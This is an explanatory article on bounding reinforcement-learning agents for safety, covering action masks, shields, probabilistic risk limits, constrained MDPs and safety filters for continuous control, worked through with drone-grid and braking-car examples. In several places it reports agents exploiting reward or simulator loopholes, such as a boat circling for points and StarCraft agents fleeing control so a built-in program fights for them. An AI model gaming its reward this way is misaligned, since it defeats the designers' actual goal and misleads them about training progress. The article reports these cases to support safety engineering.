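# Bounding the states and actions of reinforcement-learning agents for safety, and verifying what lies outside the bounds

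## What are an agent's states and actions, and what does bounding them do?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. Everything the agent interacts with is its environment. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives an observation of the new situation and a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Over many steps it learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly this way. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) lists driving, manufacturing, trading and healthcare among other uses.

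In reinforcement learning, designers write the reward and choose the training environment, but the agent learns its policy through training. This makes safety harder, because designers cannot list in advance everything the agent will do. They can still limit the damage from unexpected behaviour by restricting which actions the agent has and which situations it can get into. Saying exactly what such a restriction achieves requires a model of the agent's world, and the standard one is the Markov decision process (MDP).

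### A drone on a grid

An MDP has a set of states $S$, where a state describes the agent's situation at one moment. For each state $s$ it has a set of actions $A(s)$. A transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $r(s,a)$ scores each choice. Most versions add a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The agent's task is to find a policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected value of $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$

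Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery drone on a map with columns 1 to 6 and rows A to F. Each cell is a state, and the actions are north, east, south and west. A building stands in cells 5A and 5B, so entering either is a collision. The wind blows from the southwest. If the drone flies north from 4A, it reaches 4B with probability $p$, and the wind carries it into 5B with probability $1-p$.

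The action here is the command "north", which the drone controls completely. It only partly controls which cell it ends up in. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* draws the line between agent and environment at the limit of the agent's absolute control, so even a robot's motors count as part of the environment. The ordinary definition of an agent's actions also already allows them to be restricted state by state. In the chapter's example, a robot that collects empty cans can search, wait or recharge when its battery is low, but can only search or wait when its battery is high, because recharging then would be foolish.

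For the probabilities to be right, the state must include everything about the past that affects the future (the Markov property). The agent often sees much less. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a maze, where a view of a door could fit many places, each of which may need a different action. This view is an observation, and a model that separates observations from the hidden state is a partially observable MDP. The difference matters for safety because a wrong observation can lead an agent to break a rule. If a rule forbids flying east in 3A and the drone's positioning is one cell out, the drone could be in 3A, register 2A, and fly east.

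### Why the designers are surprised

An agent learns whatever earns reward, and the reward is somebody's approximation of the goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course but not directly for progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could keep circling and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way.

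Exploration is also dangerous, because an agent with no prior knowledge has to try actions, including harmful ones, to find out what they do. For example, a drone that learns only from experience has to fly into buildings to learn to avoid them. Könighofer and colleagues point out that even an agent that has stopped exploring and only exploits what it has learned is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions.

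Reading the finished policy doesn't help much either. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that calculates actions using a great many learned numbers. An engineer can find the line in a hand-written controller that makes the drone land when the battery is low, but the network has no such line. The engineer can give the network a state and see which action it outputs, but outside toy examples there are far too many states to check them all, and trained agents are known to struggle in states unlike those they were trained on.

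*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of this sort, 16 of them new accounts from the scientists involved. In one, two teams of agents learned hide-and-seek in a simulated playground that had no edge. The hiders, who had a head start, picked up a wall and ran away endlessly, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers enclosed the playground and penalized agents according to how far they strayed outside it. The hiders later learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the new wall, so the seekers couldn't use it. The seekers learned to "surf" on top of boxes, because the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves even when they weren't standing on the ground.

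In another case, agents commanded small armies in a benchmark built on the strategy game StarCraft II. They learned to run out of the area where they had control, at which point the game's built-in program took over and fought competently for them. Rewards rose as a result, so training seemed to be going well. The researchers had to change the logic at the boundary so that the built-in program no longer took over.

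These anecdotes are hand-picked, so they don't show how often such things happen, but they do show experienced teams missing things that look obvious afterwards. Dharna and colleagues observe that human players respect unwritten rules through common sense, while an agent is "bound only by what is actually implemented". This difference is a reason for caution as well as the reason for implementing some bounds.

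### Three things people mean by a bound

Some bounds remove actions, usually through an action mask. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) defines the mask as a function $m(s,a)$ equal to 1 or 0, which leaves the agent with the actions $\{a \in A : m(s,a) = 1\}$ in state $s$. In a neural network, the mask changes the scores from which the network computes its probabilities. Say that in 3A the network gives north a score of 1 and east a score of 3. The standard conversion makes each probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, which gives 12% for north and 88% for east. The masking formula in *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) adds the logarithm of the mask to each score. If the mask forbids east, this adds minus infinity to east's score, so its probability becomes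 exactly zero however high the original score was.

A bound can also forbid certain states, such as 5A and 5B. Since the agent controls only its actions, someone has to translate this bound into a rule about actions that looks more than one step ahead. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) count an action as verified safe only if every state it could lead to is safe and offers a safe action in turn.

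People also use "bounding" for limits on the conditions in which a system operates. For example, a drone may be limited to flying by day in winds below a set speed. Engineers write such limits down as an operational design domain, which restricts the environments the agent meets without restricting its choices. In the grid, a wind limit keeps the real chance of being blown off course close to the $1-p$ in the model.

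The reachable set connects an agent's actions to its states. It contains every state the agent can get to from its starting states using its allowed actions. More exactly, a state belongs to the set if some finite sequence of allowed actions can lead there from a starting state with non-zero probability, however small.

The grid is small enough to work this out by hand. The drone starts in 1A and can fly only north or east. The flight counts as over when it reaches row B, where the detailed part of the published example stops. Flying north from any cell in row A leads to the cell above or, with the wind, to the cell above and to the right. Flying east leads to the next cell or, with the wind, to the one diagonally above it.

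| Action removed | Cells the drone can reach | Collision cells among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5A and 5B |
| North in 4A | 10 | 5A and 5B |
| East in 4A | 9 | 5B |
| East in 3A | 7 | None |
| East in every cell | 3 | None |

Removing east in 3A stops the drone from ever entering 4A, and so from reaching either collision cell. Removing just one of the actions in 4A, right beside the building, would not be enough, because the other could still end in 5B. Removing east everywhere is just as safe, but the drone can then reach only 1B and 2B, and can't deliver packages anywhere else in the row. On the full map, more actions would have to be removed, since flying east from 4B also hits the building. A shield is a component that uses the model to compute which actions to remove in every state, and blocks or replaces them.

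### Penalties and average limits

Penalizing an agent for crashing does not rule out crashes, because for any finite penalty there is some risk low enough to be worth taking. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for flying a delivery by a short route between buildings, 8 for taking a slower, longer route, and loses 100 for a crash. If the short route ends in a crash once in a hundred flights, it earns on average $0.99 \times 10 - 0.01 \times 100 = 8.9$ points, which is more than 8. An agent that has correctly learned the best policy therefore takes the short route and crashes once in a hundred flights. Raising the penalty to 1,000 makes the long route better at that crash rate, but if the short route fails only once in a thousand flights, it averages 8.99 points and is again the better choice.

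Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone with a penalty for collisions but no shield, on a map where the wind displaced it 5% of the time. The drone learned to take the shortest and narrowest path, which had a relatively high risk of hitting a building. *VAM* (2026), a study of action masking in chess, notes that a finite penalty only discourages a forbidden move. The optimal policy gives the move zero probability only as the penalty approaches infinity. Even then, the agent has to learn to avoid the move, whereas a mask blocks it from the first step of training.

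A constrained MDP takes safety out of the reward. It adds a separate cost $c$ for unsafe events and asks for the policy with the most reward among those whose average cost stays under a limit $d$. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, set this beside the hard version, in which a function $h(s)$ is positive exactly when a state violates the constraint. Slightly simplified, the two conditions are:

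$$\text{average limit:}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t)\Big] \le d \qquad\qquad \text{hard bound:}\quad h(s_t) \le 0 \ \text{ for every } t$$

The left-hand condition averages over runs, so even the optimal policy can satisfy it and still violate the constraint in individual runs. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) applies the condition to a process that must not exceed a maximum temperature. A controller can overheat the plant on some days and still meet the limit on average over many episodes.

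*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives a small example in which the limit on average cost is 0.5. The best policy within that limit takes a costly action in half of its runs, for an average cost of exactly 0.5. Each of those runs exceeds the limit, and the other runs bring the average down. A hard shield would block the costly action altogether and so miss the best policy, which the paper counts as a drawback of hard shields. That criticism is reasonable if the cost is wear on a gearbox, but if the cost is a collision with a person, the limit is the wrong target because it allows a collision in half of all runs.

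Setting the limit to zero closes the gap in theory, because costs are never negative and an average of zero therefore rules out any positive cost. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses a zero limit on the grounds that a positive one explicitly permits some unsafety. The algorithm still has to learn to meet the limit, and *SB-TRPO* focuses on the safety of the finished policy, not on safety during training.

Soft methods have one large advantage, which Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge. Unlike hard bounds, they need no explicit model of the environment, because the agent learns the safety rules from experience. They may well be the better choice where an unsafe action does no major damage.

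### Why the bound needs no prediction

The model lets us show that a bound limits the consequences of every policy's behaviour, without predicting that behaviour. Suppose east is removed in 3A and the drone follows any policy that picks from the remaining actions. The drone starts inside the reachable set, and each allowed action leads only to cells in that set, so it never leaves. Since the set contains no collision cell, the drone doesn't crash before the example ends. This argument doesn't depend on the reward, the training or the network, so even a badly trained policy, or one written by an enemy, stays within the same seven cells.

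A walking robot supplies a practical case, again from Dharna and colleagues. Simulations of humanoid walkers commonly end a trial when the torso drops below a set height. One team removed the rule while searching for new gaits, including gaits in which the feet spend little time on the ground. They had taken a gait with no foot contact at all to be impossible. The robot promptly fell over and slid along on its hips, torso and hands in the air, its feet hardly touching the floor. The height rule had been excluding that gait all along, though the team had never imagined it. (It is a weaker rule than a shield, since it ends the trial after the fall and doesn't prevent the fall.)

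All of this depends on the transition function being right. If the model of the grid leaves out the wind, north from 4A always leads to 4B in the model. The calculation then shows that removing east in 4A is enough, because the drone can reach only eight cells and none of them is a collision. In real air, north from 4A still ends in 5B with probability $1-p$, and the bound allows the drone to go north. The proof is valid, but only for an environment without wind.

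Krasowski and colleagues therefore require a model that covers everything relevant to safety and errs on the side of including too many possible outcomes. The model can otherwise be much simpler than the real system. They conclude that provably safe reinforcement learning cannot be used where no such model is available, which leaves only methods without hard guarantees.

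## How does blocking actions keep an agent out of danger?

In the drone grid, a designer needs only a few trials to discover that removing east in 3A keeps the drone away from the building. Row A has four cells with two actions each, so there are only 256 combinations of actions to keep or remove. A map of 100 by 100 cells with four directions has $2^{40{,}000}$ combinations, so a designer needs a method that doesn't try them all. Shielding is one such method, and it starts from a description of what must never happen and a model of the environment.

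*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning. Some of the same researchers had built shields for conventional software in 2015, and Könighofer and colleagues place the method within supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham described in 1987. In that theory, a supervisor can disable some actions of a lower-level controller, which then chooses among the rest. In shielded reinforcement learning, the learning agent is the lower-level controller.

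### What must never happen

A shield enforces a safety property, which is a rule that something bad never happens. Any run that breaks such a rule does so at a definite moment, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. "The drone never hits a building" is a safety property. So is "the drone arrives within 30 minutes", because after 30 minutes the failure is final. "The drone eventually arrives" is not a safety property, because a late drone could still arrive. A shield can help with that rule only indirectly, for example by stopping the drone from using up the battery charge it needs to arrive.

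Some safety properties depend on the past. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never run dry or overflow. Each second, between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds, so whether the controller may close it depends on how long it has been open. Adding a timer to the state turns this rule into a list of unsafe states, like the collision cells on the map. There are then 602 states, made up of six combinations of valve setting and timer at each of 100 water levels, plus two end states.

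The finished shield prevents the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 100, which the rule forbids. The computation derives the 93-litre limit from the rules and the flow rates, so no engineer had to work it out.

### A game against the wind

A shield that gives an absolute guarantee must account for every possible outcome, however unlikely. To build one, Könighofer and colleagues turn the grid into a two-player game. The agent picks an action, and then an opponent, which stands for the wind, picks any possible result, whether its probability is 5% or one in a billion. If the drone flies north from 3A, the opponent can send it to 3B or 4B.

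The computation starts from the unsafe states and works backwards. In each round, it marks a state as dangerous if, for every action the agent could take there, the opponent has a reply that leads to a state already marked. Let $D_0$ be the set of unsafe states and $\text{Post}(s,a)$ the set of states that action $a$ can lead to from $s$. Then

$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{\, s : \text{for every } a \in A(s),\ \text{Post}(s,a) \text{ contains a state in } D_k \,\}$$

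The rounds continue until one marks no new states, which must happen because the model has finitely many states. The unmarked states form the safe set, also called the winning region. The shield allows an action only if every state it can lead to is in the safe set.

In the part of the grid where the drone flies only north or east and the flight ends at row B, the unsafe states are 5A and 5B. The first round marks 4A, because the opponent can send the drone into 5B whether it chooses north or east. It doesn't mark 3A, because north from there leads only to 3B or 4B. In the second round, east from 3A can lead to a marked state, but north is still safe, so the round marks nothing new and the computation stops. The shield therefore blocks east in 3A, the same bound that trial and error produced.

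Danger spreads further when the agent has fewer ways out. Suppose an air-traffic rule also removes north in 2A and 3A:

| Round | Newly dangerous | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4A | Both actions can end in 5B |
| 2 | 3A | East, the only action left, can end in 4A |
| 3 | 2A | East, the only action left, can end in 3A |
| 4 | None | 1A still has north |

The shield now has to block east in 1A, although the drone would still be up to four moves from a crash. A rule that checked only the next move would have let the drone into a corridor with no safe exit. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

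### Why the agent can't leave the safe set

Every state in the safe set has at least one allowed action, because the computation marks a state as dangerous if the opponent has a damaging reply to everything the agent could do there. Every allowed action leads back into the set. Mathematicians call such a set inductive. An agent that starts inside it never leaves, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

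As with the reachable set, this is true of any policy, so the guarantee holds during training as well as in use. Verifying a policy only after training can't prevent crashes during training, so Krasowski and colleagues leave such methods out of their survey of provably safe reinforcement learning.

If the starting state is dangerous, no shield can guarantee safety, and the designers have to relax the requirements or change the system.

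Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks no more than necessary. For any blocked action, they construct an environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far, and in which the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. The real environment might be that one, so the shield has to block the action. A vaguer model fits more environments, so it leads to a stricter shield.

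The real environment might also do something that the model rules out. In the game, any such move takes play to a "paradise state", where the agent has won for good. This is the right choice for the proof, which guarantees safety only in environments that fit the model. A shielded agent can therefore break the safety rule only if the model has already failed. That failure may not give a useful warning, since the first gust missing from the model could be the one that blows the drone into the building.

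### Offering safe actions or overwriting unsafe ones

Engineers can connect the same shield to an agent in two ways. A pre-shield gives the agent the list of allowed actions before it chooses, usually as an action mask. A post-shield checks the agent's chosen action and replaces it if it isn't allowed. Both give the same safety guarantee, but they affect learning differently.

A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a mask. Several common ones, including proximal policy optimization (PPO) and deep Q-learning, have versions that do. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that has finished training. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a post-shield has to find only one safe action, not all of them, so it often takes less computation too.

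With a post-shield, it is hard to decide which action to credit with the reward. Suppose the drone picks east in 3A, the shield substitutes north, and the drone then delivers its package. If the algorithm credits east, it learns that east is a good choice in 3A. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action the drone carried out. Alshiekh and colleagues also consider what to record for the rejected action. The algorithm can punish it, which teaches the agent to avoid it without a crash, though some unsafe actions may survive in the final policy. Or it can give the rejected action the same reward as its replacement. This is harmless while the shield is on, because choosing east in 3A has the same effect as choosing north, but if someone later removed the shield, the drone would fly east.

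Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. They tested this on a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment for unsafe ones found the best path.

Later experiments disagree about which method is best. Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection (which changes a continuous action to the nearest safe one) on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. Every method kept the system safe. Agents learned best with replacement, on average across five algorithms, and penalizing each intervention helped, unlike in the grid experiment. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) found masking significantly better than replacement in an environment where the mask left an average of about 70% of the action space available, but found little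 difference on a quadrotor. The paper suggests that masking works better when the allowed set is not too small. With so few tasks tested, it makes sense to try both. A poor choice makes the agent learn more slowly or end up with a worse policy, but doesn't make it less safe.

Neither kind of shield stops a learning algorithm from converging if the shield doesn't change over time. The shield and the environment together form another MDP, so an algorithm that converges on every MDP converges on this one.

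### Shields that allow some risk

Planning for the worst case can make a task impossible. If any sensor might fail at any moment, the plan must allow for all of them failing at once, and perhaps no action is safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore takes into account how likely each outcome is.

In the version that Könighofer and colleagues describe, the designer chooses a horizon of $h$ steps and a risk limit $\varepsilon$. The shield allows an action if the agent could still, by acting as safely as possible afterwards, keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps at or below $\varepsilon$. To compute this, let $x_h(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability from state $s$. It is always 1 in an unsafe state, and with no steps left it is 0 everywhere else. For the other states,

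$$\text{risk}_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x_{h-1}(s'), \qquad x_h(s) = \min_a \text{risk}_h(s,a)$$

Suppose the wind displaces the drone 5% of the time. Going north from 4A then has a 5% risk. Going east from 3A leads to 4A with probability 0.95, and the safest action there is north, so going east from 3A has a risk of $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$.

| Action | Risk | Shield with ε = 0 | Shield with ε = 0.03 | Shield with ε = 0.05 |
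|---|---|---|---|---|
| North in 3A | 0 | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| East in 3A | 0.0475 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| North in 4A | 0.05 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| East in 4A | 1 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |

With the two lower limits, the shield allows no action in 4A, but it has already kept the drone out of that cell. In larger models, an agent can reach a state where every action exceeds the limit. The shield then needs a fallback, such as landing or allowing only the least risky action.

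The horizon $h$ is finite because a tiny risk, repeated forever, almost certainly leads to an accident eventually. A limit on risk over all time would therefore be almost as strict as an absolute shield. A designer might set $h$ to the length of the mission or the life of the battery. Jansen and colleagues add that errors in a learned model accumulate as the horizon grows.

A shield that looks only a few steps ahead can miss danger that builds slowly, as their experiments with the game Pac-Man show. The shield looked ten steps ahead. On a small map with one ghost, it raised the share of training games that the agent won from 4% to 84%. On the largest map, which had four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield. It scored better with the shield, but looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the ghosts from eventually surrounding it.

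### A 10% risk, taken four times

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. Könighofer and colleagues show this with an agent that passes through four states. In each state, action A is harmless and action B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The total probability of reaching a bad state must not exceed 0.1.

In the first state, the shield calculates that taking B once and A from then on carries a total risk of exactly 0.1, so it allows B. If the agent survives, the shield repeats the calculation in the second state, gets 0.1 again, and allows B again. An agent that takes B all four times survives with probability $0.9^4 = 0.6561$, so its risk is about 34%, more than three times the limit. Each calculation is correct, but it covers only the risk of taking B now and being as careful as possible afterwards, and leaves out the risks the agent has already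 run. With 20 such steps and a 5% risk at each, the total would be 64%.

Könighofer and colleagues consider two stricter rules. Blocking B everywhere works here, but in other models the same approach would block every action. Allowing B only if the agent hasn't used it before would meet the limit. They don't do this because such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and because they restrict the agent for risks it has already survived. The last objection makes sense for a drone in mid-flight, because B is no more dangerous the second time. It is less convincing for a company with a thousand drones and a limit on crashes per flight, because the company cares about the total.

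*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) proves with a small example that a shield cannot always keep the probability of failure within a limit without interfering with agents that already meet it. Chance sends an agent to one of two states, each with a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit is 50%. An agent that would take the fatal action in only one of the states meets the limit, but one that would take it in both always fails. Each run reaches only one of the states, so the shield has no information about what the agent would do in the other. If the shield allows both fatal actions, the second agent exceeds the limit, and if it blocks either, it interferes with an agent that was within the limit. A similar example exists for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. A shield can be both safe and minimally restrictive in every model only when the limit is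 zero.

Heck and colleagues accept some unnecessary blocking and build shields that take the agent's history into account. These provably keep to the limit. One of their tests is a simulated drone delivery on a 13-by-8 grid, with an agent that pursues reward and disregards safety. With a limit of 20%, the results were:

| Shield | Probability of a crash | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | All |
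| Absolute | 0% | 20.7% |
| Judges each step alone | 24.0% | All |
| Uses history, built during operation | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Uses history, built beforehand from logs | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The shield that evaluated each step separately never intervened, even though the agent exceeded the limit. In a power-management task with a 1% limit, the same kind of shield allowed every action of an agent that failed 48% of the time. A stricter threshold might have worked better, but the threshold is hard to tune, and the designer would have to find the right setting by experiment. Other recent designs give the agent a risk budget for the whole run. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues attach the remaining budget to each state, and *RECREG* (2026) uses per-step budgets that add up to at most $\varepsilon$.

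### Two drones and a windy map

Könighofer and colleagues tried both an absolute and a probabilistic shield on simulated delivery drones. The agents learned with a version of PPO that accepts masks, so both shields were pre-shields. An agent earned reward for reaching its target, lost some for a collision, and lost a little for every step. Each curve in the first experiment averages five runs.

In the first experiment, a second drone shared the map. The shield was built on a model in which that drone was trying to collide with the agent, so the guarantee held however the drone actually behaved. The shielded agent never collided, in training or afterwards, and learned to deliver efficiently much faster than an unshielded one. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, but it collided many times before it learned to keep away. The shield sped up learning because avoiding the other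 drone was the hard part of the task, and the shielded agent didn't have to learn it.

The second experiment replaced the other drone with wind, which had a 5% chance of displacing the drone in a direction that varied from cell to cell. The shields checked 20 steps ahead and had risk limits of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. The lower the limit, the fewer collisions occurred in training. The shields with limits of 0.03 and 0.05 also led to faster learning and higher rewards than either no shield or the shield with a limit of 0. They let the drone fly between the buildings, slightly further from the walls than the unshielded drone did. The shield with a limit of 0 forced the drone to fly all the way around, which lowered its final reward.

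The limits of 0.03 and 0.05 did not limit the crash rate, for the reason the four-step example shows. In practice, the penalty for collisions also discouraged the agents from using all the permitted risk at every step.

Shields don't always speed up learning. Alshiekh and colleagues tested one on the Atari submarine game Seaquest, with rules about when to surface for oxygen. The shield prevented every violation but made the agent's score no better or worse. But in their driving simulation, the shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded one was still hitting walls at the end of training.

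### When a shield blocks too much

A strict shield can push an agent towards staying safe by doing very little, like a drone that avoids collisions by never leaving its depot. In another of Heck and colleagues' tests, an agent had to cross a small grid of slippery cells without falling into a pit. The absolute shield allowed only 2% of the actions that the reward-seeking agent selected. Könighofer and colleagues note that a restrictive shield can also make an agent learn worse, because experience of unsafe states sometimes helps it learn the task.

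The problem gets worse when designers have to estimate the probabilities from data and allow for error. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shielded agents trained on small datasets avoided the unsafe states but never reached the goal. With more data, they did as well as the unshielded agents, so the over-caution came from the lack of data. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues warn that when an agent collects its own data, an overly strict shield can stop all exploration and so keep the agent from collecting the data that would justify relaxing the shield.

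Jansen and colleagues suggest loosening the shield whenever the agent stops making progress and tightening it afterwards. This can get the agent moving again, but if it is stuck because the only way forward is dangerous, loosening the shield would allow it to go that way. When people could be harmed, it would be better to leave the agent stuck and let an operator decide.

### Large models and new tools

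The backward computation takes time proportional to the size of the model, which can be very large because each extra yes-or-no feature doubles the number of states. The Pac-Man game has about $10^{50}$ states, mostly because each dot in the maze may or may not still be there. The dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player, and leaving them out reduces the number of states to about $10^{12}$.

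That is still too many to handle, so Jansen and colleagues calculate the risk separately for each position and each ghost, ignore ghosts too far away to arrive within ten steps, and combine the results. The largest map took about six hours on a single processor core. Treating the ghosts separately can underestimate the risk, since the safest move away from one ghost may lead straight towards another.

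Another way to save effort is to shield only the places that matter most. Jansen and colleagues tested this in a simulated warehouse where most of the danger was near the exit. The agent completed 16% of its training runs with no shield, 31% with two crossings shielded, 59% with four and 71% with eight. Shielding more than eight made little difference. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best current methods can handle models with billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

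Until recently, connecting a shield to a learning agent took a lot of work because Tempest, the main program for computing probabilistic shields, ran from the command line, while most reinforcement-learning researchers work in Python. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, which computes a shield and attaches it to an agent from within a Python training script. The paper also provides MiniGridSafe, a set of grid worlds with slippery floors and hostile characters. MiniGridSafe automatically generates the model for each world.

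They tried the tools on two of these worlds. In one, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, and shields with risk limits of 1% and 0.1% kept violations low from the start. The unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In the other, an agent with an absolute shield quickly learned to get past a patrolling adversary, which the unshielded agent never learned to do.

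Tempest still stores every state individually, so it can handle only fairly small models. The automatic models are exact only because the same software generates both the world and its model. For any other environment, the user has to write the model by hand, and also a function that converts the agent's observations into the model's states. Sensor errors can make this function return the wrong state.

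## How are bounds enforced on continuous motion?

A shield can check the cells of a grid one by one because there are finitely many, but a car's position and speed are real numbers, so it has infinitely many possible states. Dividing position and speed into small steps makes the number of cells finite, but that number grows quickly as variables are added. With steps of 10 cm and 0.1 m/s, 200 metres of road and speeds up to 40 m/s give $2{,}000 \times 400 = 800{,}000$ cells. Adding the car's sideways position and heading, at 100 steps each, makes 8 billion. Each cell also groups slightly different states, so the model has to include everything that could happen from any of them, which makes the shield stricter.

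Control engineers therefore usually describe the safe set with a formula. They call the component that enforces it a safety filter. Like a shield, the filter checks the agent's proposed action against a model, but it works on continuous actions and changes them only as much as safety requires.

### A car approaching an obstacle

A car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a fixed obstacle. It can accelerate at 2 m/s² or brake at 5 m/s², and it makes a decision every 0.5 s. From speed $v$, braking at rate $b$ takes $v^2/(2b)$ metres, which is 40 m here. But the car keeps each acceleration for a whole period, so the filter has to add the distance covered in that time and use the speed at the end of it. If the car holds acceleration $a$ for a period $\tau$ and then brakes fully, it needs a gap of

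$$v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2 + \frac{(v+a\tau)^2}{2b}$$

| Action for the next 0.5 s | Distance covered | Speed afterwards | Braking distance from there | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 9.375 m | 17.5 m/s | 30.625 m | 40 m |
| Coast | 10 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | 50 m |
| Accelerate | 10.25 m | 21 m/s | 44.1 m | 54.35 m |

At a gap of 50 m, the filter blocks only acceleration. If the car coasts, half a second later the gap is 40 m, which is just enough to stop in if the car brakes fully at once. The guarantee still lasts indefinitely, as on the grid, because every allowed action leads to a state in which at least one action, full braking, is still safe.

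The safe set consists of every combination of gap $d$ and forward speed $v$ for which $h(d,v) = d - v^2/(2b)$ is at least zero. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this set from the constraint set, which contains every state where the car hasn't hit anything yet. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set but not in the safe set, because it can no longer stop in time.

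### Finding the safe set when the escape isn't obvious

The car's safe set is easy to find because the best escape is always to brake. An aircraft in gusty wind might do better to turn or climb. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability handles such cases with a continuous version of the drone's game against the wind. Let $l(x)$ be the distance from state $x$ to the nearest failure, negative if the system has already failed. The controller $u$ tries to keep this distance large and the disturbance $w$ tries to make it small. Slightly simplified, the value of a state is the closest approach to failure when both play as well as they can:

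$$V(x) = \min_{w}\,\max_{u}\,\min_{t \ge 0}\; l(x_t)$$

If $V(x)$ is zero or less, the controller can't guarantee that it will avoid failure. For the car with no disturbance, $l$ is the gap and the best control is full braking, so $V$ equals $h$ while the car is moving forwards. At 20 m/s and 50 m, $V$ is 10, because a car that brakes now stops 10 m short. A "least-restrictive" filter lets the agent take any action while $V$ is positive and switches to the control that best avoids failure when $V$ reaches zero.

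Software usually finds $V$ by solving a differential equation on a grid of points, so this method has the same problem as enumeration. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) used $101 \times 281 \times 181$ points, about 5.1 million, for a simulated robot described by only two coordinates and a heading. Krasowski and colleagues call the method infeasible beyond four state variables. Neural networks can approximate $V$ for larger systems, but approximation errors can put the boundary in the wrong place.

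The guarantee also assumes that the filter can act at the exact moment $V$ reaches zero, but the car can act only every half second. At 50 m its $V$ is still positive, so a plain least-restrictive filter would let it accelerate. By the next decision it would have 39.75 m left and need 44.1 m to stop.

Borquez measured this effect with the robot in a small enclosure with four round obstacles. To rule out other causes of failure, Borquez used an exact model and had the controller under the filter ignore the obstacles. With decisions every 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, only 5 to 11 of every 100 runs stayed safe. Borquez then enlarged the danger zone to include every state from which the robot could enter the original zone within one decision period, whatever it did. This raised the safe runs to 67 to 86 of every 100.

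The paper includes a proof that the enlarged zone prevents failures, yet at least 14 runs in each hundred still failed. The proof assumes that the escape manoeuvre works once it starts, but the manoeuvre was calculated for steering that can change continuously, and the robot could change its steering only once per period. The car doesn't have this problem, because it escapes by braking at a constant rate. Its enlarged zone would begin at 54.35 m, and the filter would brake there even if the agent chose only to coast.

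### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A control barrier function avoids the sudden switch at the boundary. It is a function $h$, positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, with a condition on how fast it may fall:

$$\dot h(s,a) \ge -\alpha\, h(s)$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. More general versions allow a function of $h$ on the right-hand side. The condition lets the margin shrink quickly far from the edge but not at all at the edge. The filter selects the action closest to the agent's choice that meets the condition. If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as acceleration does for the car, finding that action is a quadratic program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly.

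For the car, $\dot h = -v(1 + a/b)$, so the condition becomes

$$a \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

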